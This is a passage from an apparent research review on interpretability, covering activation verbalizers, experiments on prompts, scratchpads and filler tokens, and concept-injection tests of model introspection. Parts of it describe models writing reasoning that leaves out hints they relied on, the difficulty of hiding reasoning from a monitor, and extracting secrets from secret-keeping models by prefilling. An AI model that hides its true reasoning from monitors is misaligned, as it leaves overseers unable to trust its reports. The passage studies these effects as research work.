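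That is good evidence that the verbalizer isn't merely guessing from the question. It doesn't rule out Li and colleagues' concern that a verbalizer could reconstruct the source text and answer from that, because the details were facts in the text. Reconstruction can work very well for this sort of question. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained models only to recover the source text, then refined them with preference training. One 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.520 when reading the activations of a 24-billion-parameter model. Verbalizers built from the larger model itself and trained directly on questions scored 0.496 and 0.516.

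Natural language autoencoders don't use questions. One model describes an activation in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the description scores. But the activation depends only on the text and the target model's weights, so an accurate description of the *text* could be enough to rebuild it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that training usually starts with descriptions of this kind, as both models first train on activations paired with summaries of the preceding text.

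Longer training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more truthful. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that they became more useful for predicting the target's behavior but also contained more unsupported details. Chen's alternative, which trains the descriptions to match a range of possible activations, kept the gains with fewer of these details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint or a fabrication. Every score improved early in training, but some then got worse.

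### Recovering, using and reporting

When an oracle names the secret word, the word was recoverable from the target's activations. We also have reason to think the target uses the word, because the hints it gives in the game fit the word, but the oracle's answer alone wouldn't show this. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* accordingly describes its output as a readout, not a causal explanation.

Testing whether the model uses the information would take an intervention like Jiang's, which is harder to carry out with a verbalizer. A linear probe at least provides a direction to delete, whereas an oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activations led to it. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for a tool that can answer any question.

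An oracle's recovery of information also does not show that the target could report it. A target can report more than an oracle recovers, or less. Karvonen and colleagues' fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people, far more than the oracles recovered, yet they scored almost at chance when the same facts came up as yes-or-no questions. The secret-keeping models refused to reveal their secrets when asked directly. But the researchers who built them had found that a model would sometimes give its secret away when made to continue the *user's* message from an opening such as "The secret is". On one of three kinds of secret, this method still worked better than the oracle.

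## Experiments on prompts and scratchpads

Researchers can test how prompts and scratchpads affect a model's answers by changing the text and measuring the score. Much of this work goes back to the sentence "Let's think step by step." In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put it at the start of the answers of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school math problems.

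The sentence contains no arithmetic, and Kojima and colleagues took the result as a hint of untapped abilities. At least four things could produce such a gain, and more than one may be at work:

- The prompt cues a skill the model already has.
- The written text stores intermediate results for the model to read back.
- The extra tokens give the model more computation, whatever words they contain.
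- Worked examples in the prompt supply the method.

The last of these can't explain the 2022 result, because the prompt contained no examples, but it matters for the many tests that do include examples.

### Changing the wording

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 openings on MultiArith, including these:

| Opening of the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
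| Let's think | 57.5 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| None | 17.7 |

"First," worked almost as well as the full sentence, probably because text that begins that way tends to go on with a step. The irrelevant openings did nothing, so extra words before the answer aren't enough, and the opening has to get the model to write out its working. The model also has to be able to do the steps once it starts, and smaller models gained little.

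Part of an apparent gain can also come from formatting. In one task, a coin starts heads up, people either flip it or leave it alone four times, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. Without step-by-step working, the model scored 12.8% with one phrase for requesting the final answer and 53.8% with another. Guessing would give about 50%, so the lower score mostly reflects answers in the wrong form. Step-by-step working raised the score from 12.8% to 91.4%, but rewording the request alone produced about half of that gain.

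### Worked examples with bad reasoning

Prompts with worked examples scored higher than the sentence alone. With eight worked examples, text-davinci-002 reached 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, compared with 33.8% and 15.6% when the eight examples gave only questions and answers. The steps in the examples clearly mattered, and the obvious guess is that they taught the model how to solve the problems.

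Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested that guess in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* by writing examples whose reasoning was wrong. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and the task is to find how many are left after they eat 35. The correct working adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version calculates that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. Other versions shuffled the steps or replaced them with steps about different numbers and topics.

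| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 15.4 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 |
| Steps out of order | 23.1 |
| Steps unrelated to the question | 11.0 |

Wang and colleagues report that the invalid examples kept over 80% of the performance. A fairer measure is the gain over the answers-only baseline, of which they kept about 73%. When the model then got a new problem right, its own working was almost always sound, although it had seen only unsound working in the prompt. It must have learned to do these problems in training. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports a similar result on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of difficult tasks. Illogical examples worked nearly as well as logical ones and better than examples with answers alone.

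The examples did convey how to lay out an answer, starting from the numbers in the question and taking the steps in order. When the steps had nothing to do with the question, the model did worse than with no steps. Kojima and colleagues saw the same dependence on layout when they used worked examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense. These examples raised accuracy on multiple-choice algebra from 22.4% to 31.9%. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, accuracy with the same examples was only 27.0%, far below the accuracy with "Let's think step by step" and no examples.

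All of this depends on the task being familiar to the model. The training data of a model trained on much of the internet includes many word problems about chocolates. For a cipher that someone invented last week, the examples would have to contain the method, so examples with invalid decoding should be useless. An evaluator can therefore run the invalid version to find out, with little extra work, whether the task is familiar or the examples have to teach it.

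### Dots in place of reasoning

If a scratchpad helps by giving the model more computation, meaningless tokens should help too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter dialogue model and eight multiple-choice tests. They replaced the model's written reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning it had written for each question. Accuracy didn't improve on any of the tests and fell slightly on some.

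*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers can nevertheless learn to use dots. The researchers trained a small model, with 34 million weights, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list such as 01, 10, 73, 27 and must decide whether any three items add up to 00, adding each column separately and keeping only the last digit. Here 10, 73 and 27 do. On lists of 12 items, with three digits each, the model scored 66% when it answered at once, which is close to guessing, and 100% when it had dots to work with.

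The dots help because the activations at each one can hold the sum of one pair. A later layer can check whether a third item brings any pair's sum to zero. No pair's sum depends on another's, so the model can compute them all in parallel. Filler can't help with the five-book puzzle, which needs sequential steps that filler doesn't add.

Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues had mixed the dotted training examples with others that wrote out all the pair sums. When they trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed around 71% on lists of 14, the same as with no dots. When the written examples instead used a procedure in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as in ordinary reasoning, eight of nine models failed to apply what they had learned from them to the dotted examples.

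So it was a surprise when much larger models turned out to use filler without any training for it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, credit the discovery to Ryan Greenblatt, who tested recent commercial models with filler and with repeated copies of the question. In one of his tests, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts together from 18% to 34%. Brauer and colleagues then found the effect in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2:

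| Kind of question | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler (%) | Kimi K2, without → with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54 → 72 | not given |
| Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| A chain of simple equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Two results suggest that the filler does more than cue the model to take more care. Filler placed *before* the question didn't help, as we would expect if the model uses the dots to work on the question, since each token can draw only on the text before it. Brauer and colleagues also found that the dots carried information specific to the question. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored activations at 100 dots from one question's run into the other's. The answer to the question the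 activations came from then rose from about 96th to about 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

DeepSeek V3 gained only three points from filler on sums of two facts. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on the letter questions and nothing on addition. Counting and alphabet sequences helped less when scrambled, apparently because scrambled sequences are distracting. Even so, the 2023 finding that filler does nothing no longer holds for language models in general.

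### Cutting and corrupting the working

Replacing the whole scratchpad shows what the tokens do without their content. To see how much the content matters, Lanham and colleagues also cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. When the researchers planted a mistake by changing the 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

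On other tests, the text had little effect on the answer. The scores below for cutting the text and for adding mistakes to it are 0 if the change never alters the answer, and they rise the more often it does.

| Test | Accuracy without scratchpad (%) | Accuracy with scratchpad (%) | Effect of cuts | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
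| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the algebra test, the model's answer after the full working differed from its immediate answer more than 60% of the time. On the science tests, this happened less than 10% of the time, so the model's answer was usually fixed before it wrote anything. The working changed many answers on LogiQA but barely changed accuracy, which shows that a scratchpad can influence a model's answers without improving them overall. Rewording the text made little difference, so the useful information was in its meaning and not in a hidden code of punctuation or word choice.

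A mistake planted in the scratchpad can make the model's answer wrong even if the model didn't need the scratchpad to solve the problem. But without a scratchpad, the model's accuracy on AQuA was 28%, not much better than the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so it clearly couldn't solve most of these problems in one go.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the cutting test into a finer measure. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after only the first *k* tokens of its working, and *p*_T the probability after all *T* of them. The causal importance of reasoning is

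$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two predictions are. If the model is as sure of its answer at the first token as at the last, CIR is zero.

A second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), uses a different model as the reader. The reader receives the working with the answer deleted, once with the question and once without, and SR is the share of cases in which it reaches the same answer both times. Vague working scores low because the reader needs the question to reach its answer. The test is lenient, since working can pass with steps missing.

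Yu and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Across 40 puzzle tasks, CIR fell on 19 and SR on 17, and on 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1. To check whether the text on the low-scoring tasks really contributed little, they trained other copies to answer without writing out any working. Where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies scored about 5 points higher on average than the copies that wrote out their working. Where either measure was high, the copies that wrote out their working scored 18 points higher. An evaluator who saw pages of reasoning on the low-scoring tasks would therefore have been wrong to credit the model with reasoning through them.

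### Planted hints

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, but answers C when a note attached to the question suggests C. It supports the second answer with a paragraph of chemistry that never mentions the note, even though the changed answer shows that the note had an effect.

Researchers have found this pattern repeatedly, according to a summary by Brauer and colleagues. In 2023, Miles Turpin's group showed that models write plausible reasoning that leaves out biasing features planted in the examples in their prompts. In 2025, Yanda Chen's group found that newer models trained to reason at length often failed to mention hints they had relied on. They disclosed the hints less than 20% of the time in many settings, though much more often in others. Similarly, the shoppers who chose the stockings on the far right gave other reasons for their choice.

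*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It tests this on cases that would count as unfaithful in a hint study, replacing the chain of thought with three dots and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, the chain of thought was helping to produce it, even though it didn't mention the hint.

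That seems right, but it answers a narrower question than the hint studies ask. The paragraph of chemistry might be a necessary part of how the model gets to C and still omit the reason it was heading for C in the first place. A scratchpad is text the model uses, and how much it uses varies by task. Treating it as a full record of why the model answered as it did requires something more, namely that nothing important happened outside the text. The hint studies show that this often fails, and the dots are an extreme case, since they record nothing at all. (Someone with access to the activations can do better. Brauer and colleagues recovered the hidden intermediate values for 82% to 94% of correctly answered questions.)

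The record is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Scott Emmons and others arguing that on such tasks models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor unless they get substantial help. If the model has to write down the order of the books to keep track of them, a reader can see the order too, but still may not learn why the model was tracking them.

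### Taking the scratchpad away

The most direct test is to require an immediate answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) did this with two open-weight models on 25 tasks.

| Task | LLaMA 3.1 8B, direct → scratchpad (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B, direct → scratchpad (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9 → 85 | 20 → 90 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 16 → 45 | 13 → 74 |
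| Judging statements about sports | 74 → 79 | 70 → 75 |
| Recommending a film | 63 → 53 | 66 → 60 |
| Mean of all 25 | 46 → 69 | 52 → 77 |

Scratchpads help most with arithmetic and with tracking objects. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* found the same pattern in an analysis of over 100 papers and in its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, a scratchpad made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign.

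Mehrafarin and Konstas then tested whether the models could get the benefit of a scratchpad without writing one. They copied the activations at each scratchpad token, one token at a time, into the last position of a direct prompt, which asked for only the answer. This produced the correct answer for 17% of the copied states in LLaMA and 28% in Qwen. For each question, they averaged the states that had worked, subtracted half the average of those that hadn't, and turned the direct prompt's activations to point in the resulting direction. Mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in LLaMA and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. Both models scored higher than they had with scratchpads and wrote only about 19 tokens per question.

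The 85% figure can't be fairly compared with the scratchpad result, because the researchers used the correct answers to pick out the states that worked, while the scratchpad had no access to those answers. With around 200 states to try per question, some will produce the right option by luck, particularly on yes-or-no questions, just as one of a thousand prompts will happen to score well with a model that is guessing. The figure therefore doesn't show that the models could answer all along without the scratchpad.

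Luck can't fully explain the result, since a GSM8K answer could be any number and 26% of LLaMA's copied states still led to the right one. But those states came from a run in which the model wrote out its working. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, the gain disappeared, and a first attempt to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone gave no gain either. On GSM8K the model also went on to write about 39 tokens of short calculations, so it still used a scratchpad to some extent. The experiment shows that activations can carry over the products of a scratchpad in place of words, but the evidence so far is that the model couldn't have produced them without writing.

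### Whether the ban is a fair test

Someone could object that any test forbidding a scratchpad measures a system nobody uses. Yu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning on written reasoning as a standard part of training, so a current model often writes out its working without being told to, and its users benefit from that. The score may even understate what the model can do without a scratchpad, because a model trained to write before answering is in an unfamiliar position when it can't. To test Kimi K2.5 without a scratchpad, Brauer and colleagues had to start its reply with an empty block of reasoning.

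The objection succeeds against anyone who uses the ban to show that a model "can't really" do math. A model that writes the steps itself and gets the answer can do the problem with a scratchpad, which is usually what a user wants to know. The objection is weaker against an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could work out a plan without leaving any readable trace, because only a test without a scratchpad can show this. It also applies only to text that the model writes for itself, not to steps that an evaluator puts in the prompt.

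### Which explanation fits which task

For multi-step arithmetic and tracking objects as they move, a scratchpad helps mainly by storing intermediate results. Models do badly without the written steps, and on algebra, cutting or corrupting those steps changes their answers. A phrase like "Let's think step by step" matters because it gets the model to start writing. The method itself comes from training, as the invalid examples show. These prompts therefore reveal an ability to solve the problems with a scratchpad, rather than in one pass, which the model mostly can't do.

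Extra computation explains part of the gain on problems that split into parts the model can handle in parallel, such as looking up two facts, but only in some recent large models or in small ones trained for the purpose. This account doesn't easily explain why filler also doubled the scores on chains of equations, where each step depends on the last. The chains were probably short enough to solve in one forward pass, and the filler gave the model more computation for doing so. If so, filler should stop helping once the chains are too long for a single pass.

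On questions of common sense or general knowledge, a scratchpad often helps little. The text written in it changes few answers and sometimes makes them worse.

The idea that examples in the prompt teach the model the method is the least tested. Examples mainly show the model what a good answer looks like when the problem is familiar, but they could supply the whole method when the task is new. The experiments with invalid reasoning do not test this possibility, because they used arithmetic and factual questions, where the model could rely on what it had already learned.

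## Introspection tests on models not trained for the task

A model's report about its own internal state is harder to check than its answer to an algebra problem, because usually nobody knows what the state was. Researchers get around this with a technique called concept injection, in which they put a known state into the model and then ask the model about it.

### How concept injection works

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, ran the best-known version of this test on the company's Claude models. To inject the concept of bread, the procedure goes roughly as follows:

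1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it begins to reply.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The difference is a vector, or list of numbers, that stands for bread.
3. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on half the trials. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
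4. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, keep adding the bread vector to its activations at that layer.

If *h* is the list of activations at one token and *v* the bread vector, the model carries on with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where *α* is the strength of the injection. A weak injection has no visible effect, and a very strong one makes the model ramble about bread or produce garbled text.

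An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model can also infer the injection from an odd word in its own text, as any reader could. After one injection of "amphitheaters", a model denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought.

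Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Guessing can't easily explain a 20% success rate with no false alarms.

Lindsey also ran controls on Opus 4.1. The same injections didn't make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". Random vectors had to be much stronger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials. The explanation in the prompt mattered a lot. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

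### A document that raised detection

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a longer explanation would help more, using the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept vector only while the model processed an opening exchange, and removed it before asking about the injection. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model could detect it only from activations stored during the opening exchange. The researchers started the model's reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word was "yes".

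The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so the model almost always denied that there was an injection. The researchers then added a document arguing that language models can introspect. It explains how information from earlier activations reaches later tokens and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document in the prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

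The document can't have supplied the answer, because it was the same on every trial and gave no clue about whether an injection had taken place. The injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.5 without the document and by about 80 with it. A greater general readiness to say "yes" doesn't explain this difference, because it would have raised the odds on trials with and without an injection and left the multiplier roughly the same. These figures are averages over nine concepts, so the calculation is rough, but the document clearly made the answer depend much more on the injection.

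Evidence also suggests that the model registered the injection without the document. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into word probabilities. Injections produced a strong "yes" signal near layer 60 of 64, but it faded before the output. The pattern was similar across prompts.

The other prompts make it less plausible that the document created the ability to *report* the injection by connecting an internal signal to an answer, much as the worksheet connected the boy's multiplication and subtraction. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations, pairing each of four ways of asking with one of five background texts or with none. In the table, accuracy is the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so guessing gives 50%.

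| Model | Question about | Added text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | an injected thought | none | 50.1 |
| Qwen 32B | an injected thought | document on introspection | 69.6 |
| Qwen 32B | a "particularly salient" concept | none | 68 |
| Qwen 32B | a "particularly salient" concept | meaningless filler | 84 |
| Llama 70B | an injected thought | none | 75.2 |
| Llama 70B | an injected thought | document on introspection | 37.9 |
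| Qwen 72B | an injected thought | none | 55 |
| Qwen 72B | an injected thought | document on introspection | 88.6 |

The filler was "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use to fill a page, so in this condition, at least, the added text didn't teach the model how to introspect. But the question was also vaguer. An injected concept is salient, so the model could answer "yes" on that basis without detecting any interference. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. They also found that the smaller Qwen model did at least as well when they told it, falsely, that they had fine-tuned its weights, so it apparently couldn't tell what kind of intervention had taken place.

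In Llama 70B, the document raised the false positive rate to 97%. The accuracy figure implies that the model said "yes" on about 73% of trials with an injection, so it was less likely to report a thought when one had been injected. An evaluator who left out the trials without injections would have recorded a detection rate of about 73%.

The same document therefore brought out a real sensitivity in one model and produced mostly false reports in another. In Qwen 32B, the document seems to have revealed the sensitivity rather than created it, since the sensitivity also shows up inside the network without the document and in the model's answers when it is given irrelevant text. Still, 84% isn't a fair estimate of how well the model detects injections, because it was the best result among 24 combinations and some of its advantage would probably disappear on new concepts.

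### What earlier training contributed

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found another sign that models suppress these reports. Training a model to refuse harmful requests creates a direction in its activations associated with refusal. When the researchers removed that direction from Gemma 3 27B, the model's detection rate for injected thoughts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Removing a direction adds no information about injected thoughts, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to detect them.

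Pretraining does not account for all of this ability. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, and the base models Lindsey tested couldn't tell the difference either. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. The ability was absent after supervised fine-tuning and appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. When the researchers repeated DPO with 5,000 ordinary preference pairs, the detection rate exceeded the false positive rate by about 14 percentage points. The difference almost vanished when they shuffled the preferences.

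Surprisingly, training on ordinary preferences between answers has this effect. Macar and colleagues found part of the mechanism in Gemma. Certain features, or patterns of activation, promote the answer "No" by default, and many kinds of injections switch them off. This behavior was much weaker in the base model, so preference training seems to have created part of the ability. The test can still be said to have revealed that ability, because the developers finished the training before anyone tested the model.

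### Models that say "yes" to everything

Injecting a vector into a model may simply make it more likely to say "yes". In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how far injections moved the model's preference from "no" toward "yes", both on the question about an injected thought and on questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question were almost identical (*r* = 0.999).

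At the first layer and the highest strength, the detection test's apparent accuracy was 97.3% after the researchers corrected for the model's strong initial preference for "no". The injection raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by an average of 3.19 points, from −3.96, so the model would usually still have answered "no". Its preference shifted slightly more, by 3.22 points, on the questions about impossible things.

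Macar and colleagues report that Godet saw a similar effect in Mistral 22B, another fairly small model. That effect doesn't explain the results for Opus 4.1 or Qwen 32B, which kept answering "no" to questions with obvious answers. But such questions are an easy control, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked ones that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injections raised the probability of "yes" on these by up to 25.8 percentage points. The increase on the introspection question was larger with the introspection document, at 39.1 points, but smaller with several other prompts.

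Hahami and colleagues then used tasks in which a preference for "yes" couldn't help. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. The 8B model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. Both results held only for injections in the early layers. The model's answers about location were therefore informative, even though its yes-or-no answers were worthless.

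### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's test on two much larger open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Neither model reported a thought when there was no injection.

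Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The same model also answers "apple" 97% of the time when someone asks it to name a word. If it had partial access to the injected concept, it should have made near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants made up reasons for their choices.

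The timing of the guesses fits this account. In Qwen, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and correct ones after about 15 to 43, depending on the layer. The continuing injection may have needed time to push the model away from its usual answer. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected about as many injections as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially after injections in later layers.

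Their controls were also worded more like the original question. At many layers, Qwen under injection reported an injection in *another* model as often as in itself. Even at a layer where its reports about itself stood out, it answered that it felt it had hands on 29% of trials, and agreed on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the best layers, it reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with any of the control claims, so some of the effect remains. Without these controls, though, the detection rate would have included a good deal of general agreement with strange suggestions.

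Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence that information about which concept was injected reaches the later layers of a model. They gave Qwen 32B a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. Activations near the end of the network carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows that the injection's effects persist, not that the model recognizes them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. Results also varied greatly by concept. With the introspection document, the readout picked "programming" almost every time it was injected, but it also picked "programming" 43% of the time when averaged across all nine injected concepts.

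### Causal bypass

When researchers inject the concept of bread into a model, it may name bread only because the injection made the word more likely, as in the earlier example of "love". This would be causal bypass, in which an intervention causes a correct self-report without acting through the reported state. Macar and colleagues credit the term to Morris and Plunkett.

Morris and Plunkett regard the detection question as the best available defense. The bread vector has no obvious connection to the idea of *being injected*, so it shouldn't directly push the model to say that it detects an injection. Lederman and Mahowald's results support this distinction between detection and naming, since ending the injection early reduced correct naming much more than detection.

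One reply is that models can plan a few words ahead, so a model pushed toward talking about bread could answer "Yes, I detect an injected thought" because that answer lets it bring up bread next. It could then say "yes" without having registered the injection.

To test whether models say "yes" only to bring up the injected concept, Lindsey's prompt told Opus 4.1 to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention an injected concept such as bread after either answer, but it still detected 18% of injections. Macar and colleagues used a prompt that rewarded detection but penalized any mention of a concept, and their models still detected some injections without false positives. These results are strong evidence against that explanation. A harder test would be to warn the model about thoughts of trumpets and then inject bread, because saying "yes" would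 be a less natural way to bring up bread.

In their naming test, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the vector before asking the question and had the model answer with a number from a shuffled list, so the vector could not directly make the model say the word. But a later layer could still match the persisting trace of "bread" to the word on the list. The model would then be reading the altered state, but not necessarily recognizing it as altered.

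### Confusing a prompt with an injection

Singh and colleagues accept that models can detect injections and ask what they are detecting. In Lindsey's test, "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that can recognize only that something is unusual would get the same score as one that can recognize the alteration.

To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and put an instruction such as "You are obsessed with sushi" in the prompt before the usual explanation of the experiment. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had done well at telling injections from ordinary trials, but they often classified these manipulated prompts as injections too. When the researchers added a separate answer for manipulated text, Llama performed near chance and favored "injection", while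 Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

This shows that the models can't reliably identify where a disturbance came from, but it is less clear that they lack access to their internal states. A manipulated prompt also changes the activations, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that a model might detect the change but misidentify its source. Singh and colleagues themselves say that a real internal monitor might not be able to identify the origin of what it detects.

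*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* instead replies that detecting an internal anomaly can itself be introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it into words. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. If a developer wants to know whether a model will notice tampering with its activations, an anomaly detector is useful even if it sometimes reacts to strange prompts, but its alarms wouldn't show that tampering had occurred.

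### What an outsider could find out

The privileged access requirement compares a model's access to its own states with someone else's access to them. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Siyuan Song and colleagues imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes her and shows her the thermometer. She can correctly report that she has a fever, and her body's temperature caused her report, but she hasn't introspected, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

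In one test, four commercial models each wrote a factual, neutral or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether their own temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the setting was. They judged their own settings no better than other models did, and no better than chance.

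*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* defends the lighter requirement of a causal chain, which lets researchers understand the mechanism without settling what else introspection involves. Song and colleagues answer that a report that meets only this requirement has no practical advantage over asking an outside evaluator. They are right if the purpose is to learn something about a model that its text doesn't already show.

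The comparison with another model also needs care. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), who asked models for judgments about language in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, warn that a model may predict itself better than it predicts others because the models had different training data. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), the similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage of self-reports. A good comparison model is therefore as similar as possible to the one being tested.

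Sometimes a much simpler predictor can match a model on a test that appears to require introspection. Li Ji-An and colleagues gave each of a set of sentences one of two labels, according to the activations it produced in a model. From some labeled examples, the model learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe on only the initial word vectors, before the network's layers had processed them. For labels based on the main direction of variation in the activations, the probe was at least as accurate as the model. When the researchers instead based the labels on an arbitrary direction unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

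The same problem appeared in a study of conflicting beliefs. A model saw evidence that contradicted something it had learned, such as a claim that the capital of France was Rome. Cases were sorted into three groups by how strongly the model's activations favored each answer, and the model had to predict which group each case belonged to. On one version of the task, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. A probe that received only the initial vectors for the two entities, such as "Paris" and "Rome", and none of the misleading evidence, was right 55% of the time.

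Concept injection avoids this problem because the text contains no clue about the injection, so an outsider who sees only the text has to guess. But an outsider who can also examine the activations may find the injection easily.

### Finding the injection in an untrained network

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences by adding a vector four times as large as the typical activations, then asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence it was. On the same trials, they tested a linear probe trained to identify the sentence from the model's activations at the point where the answer would begin. Chance accuracy is 11.1%.

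| State of the network | Layer injected | Probe (%) | Model's own answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0 | 37.2 | not given |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1 | 89.6 |
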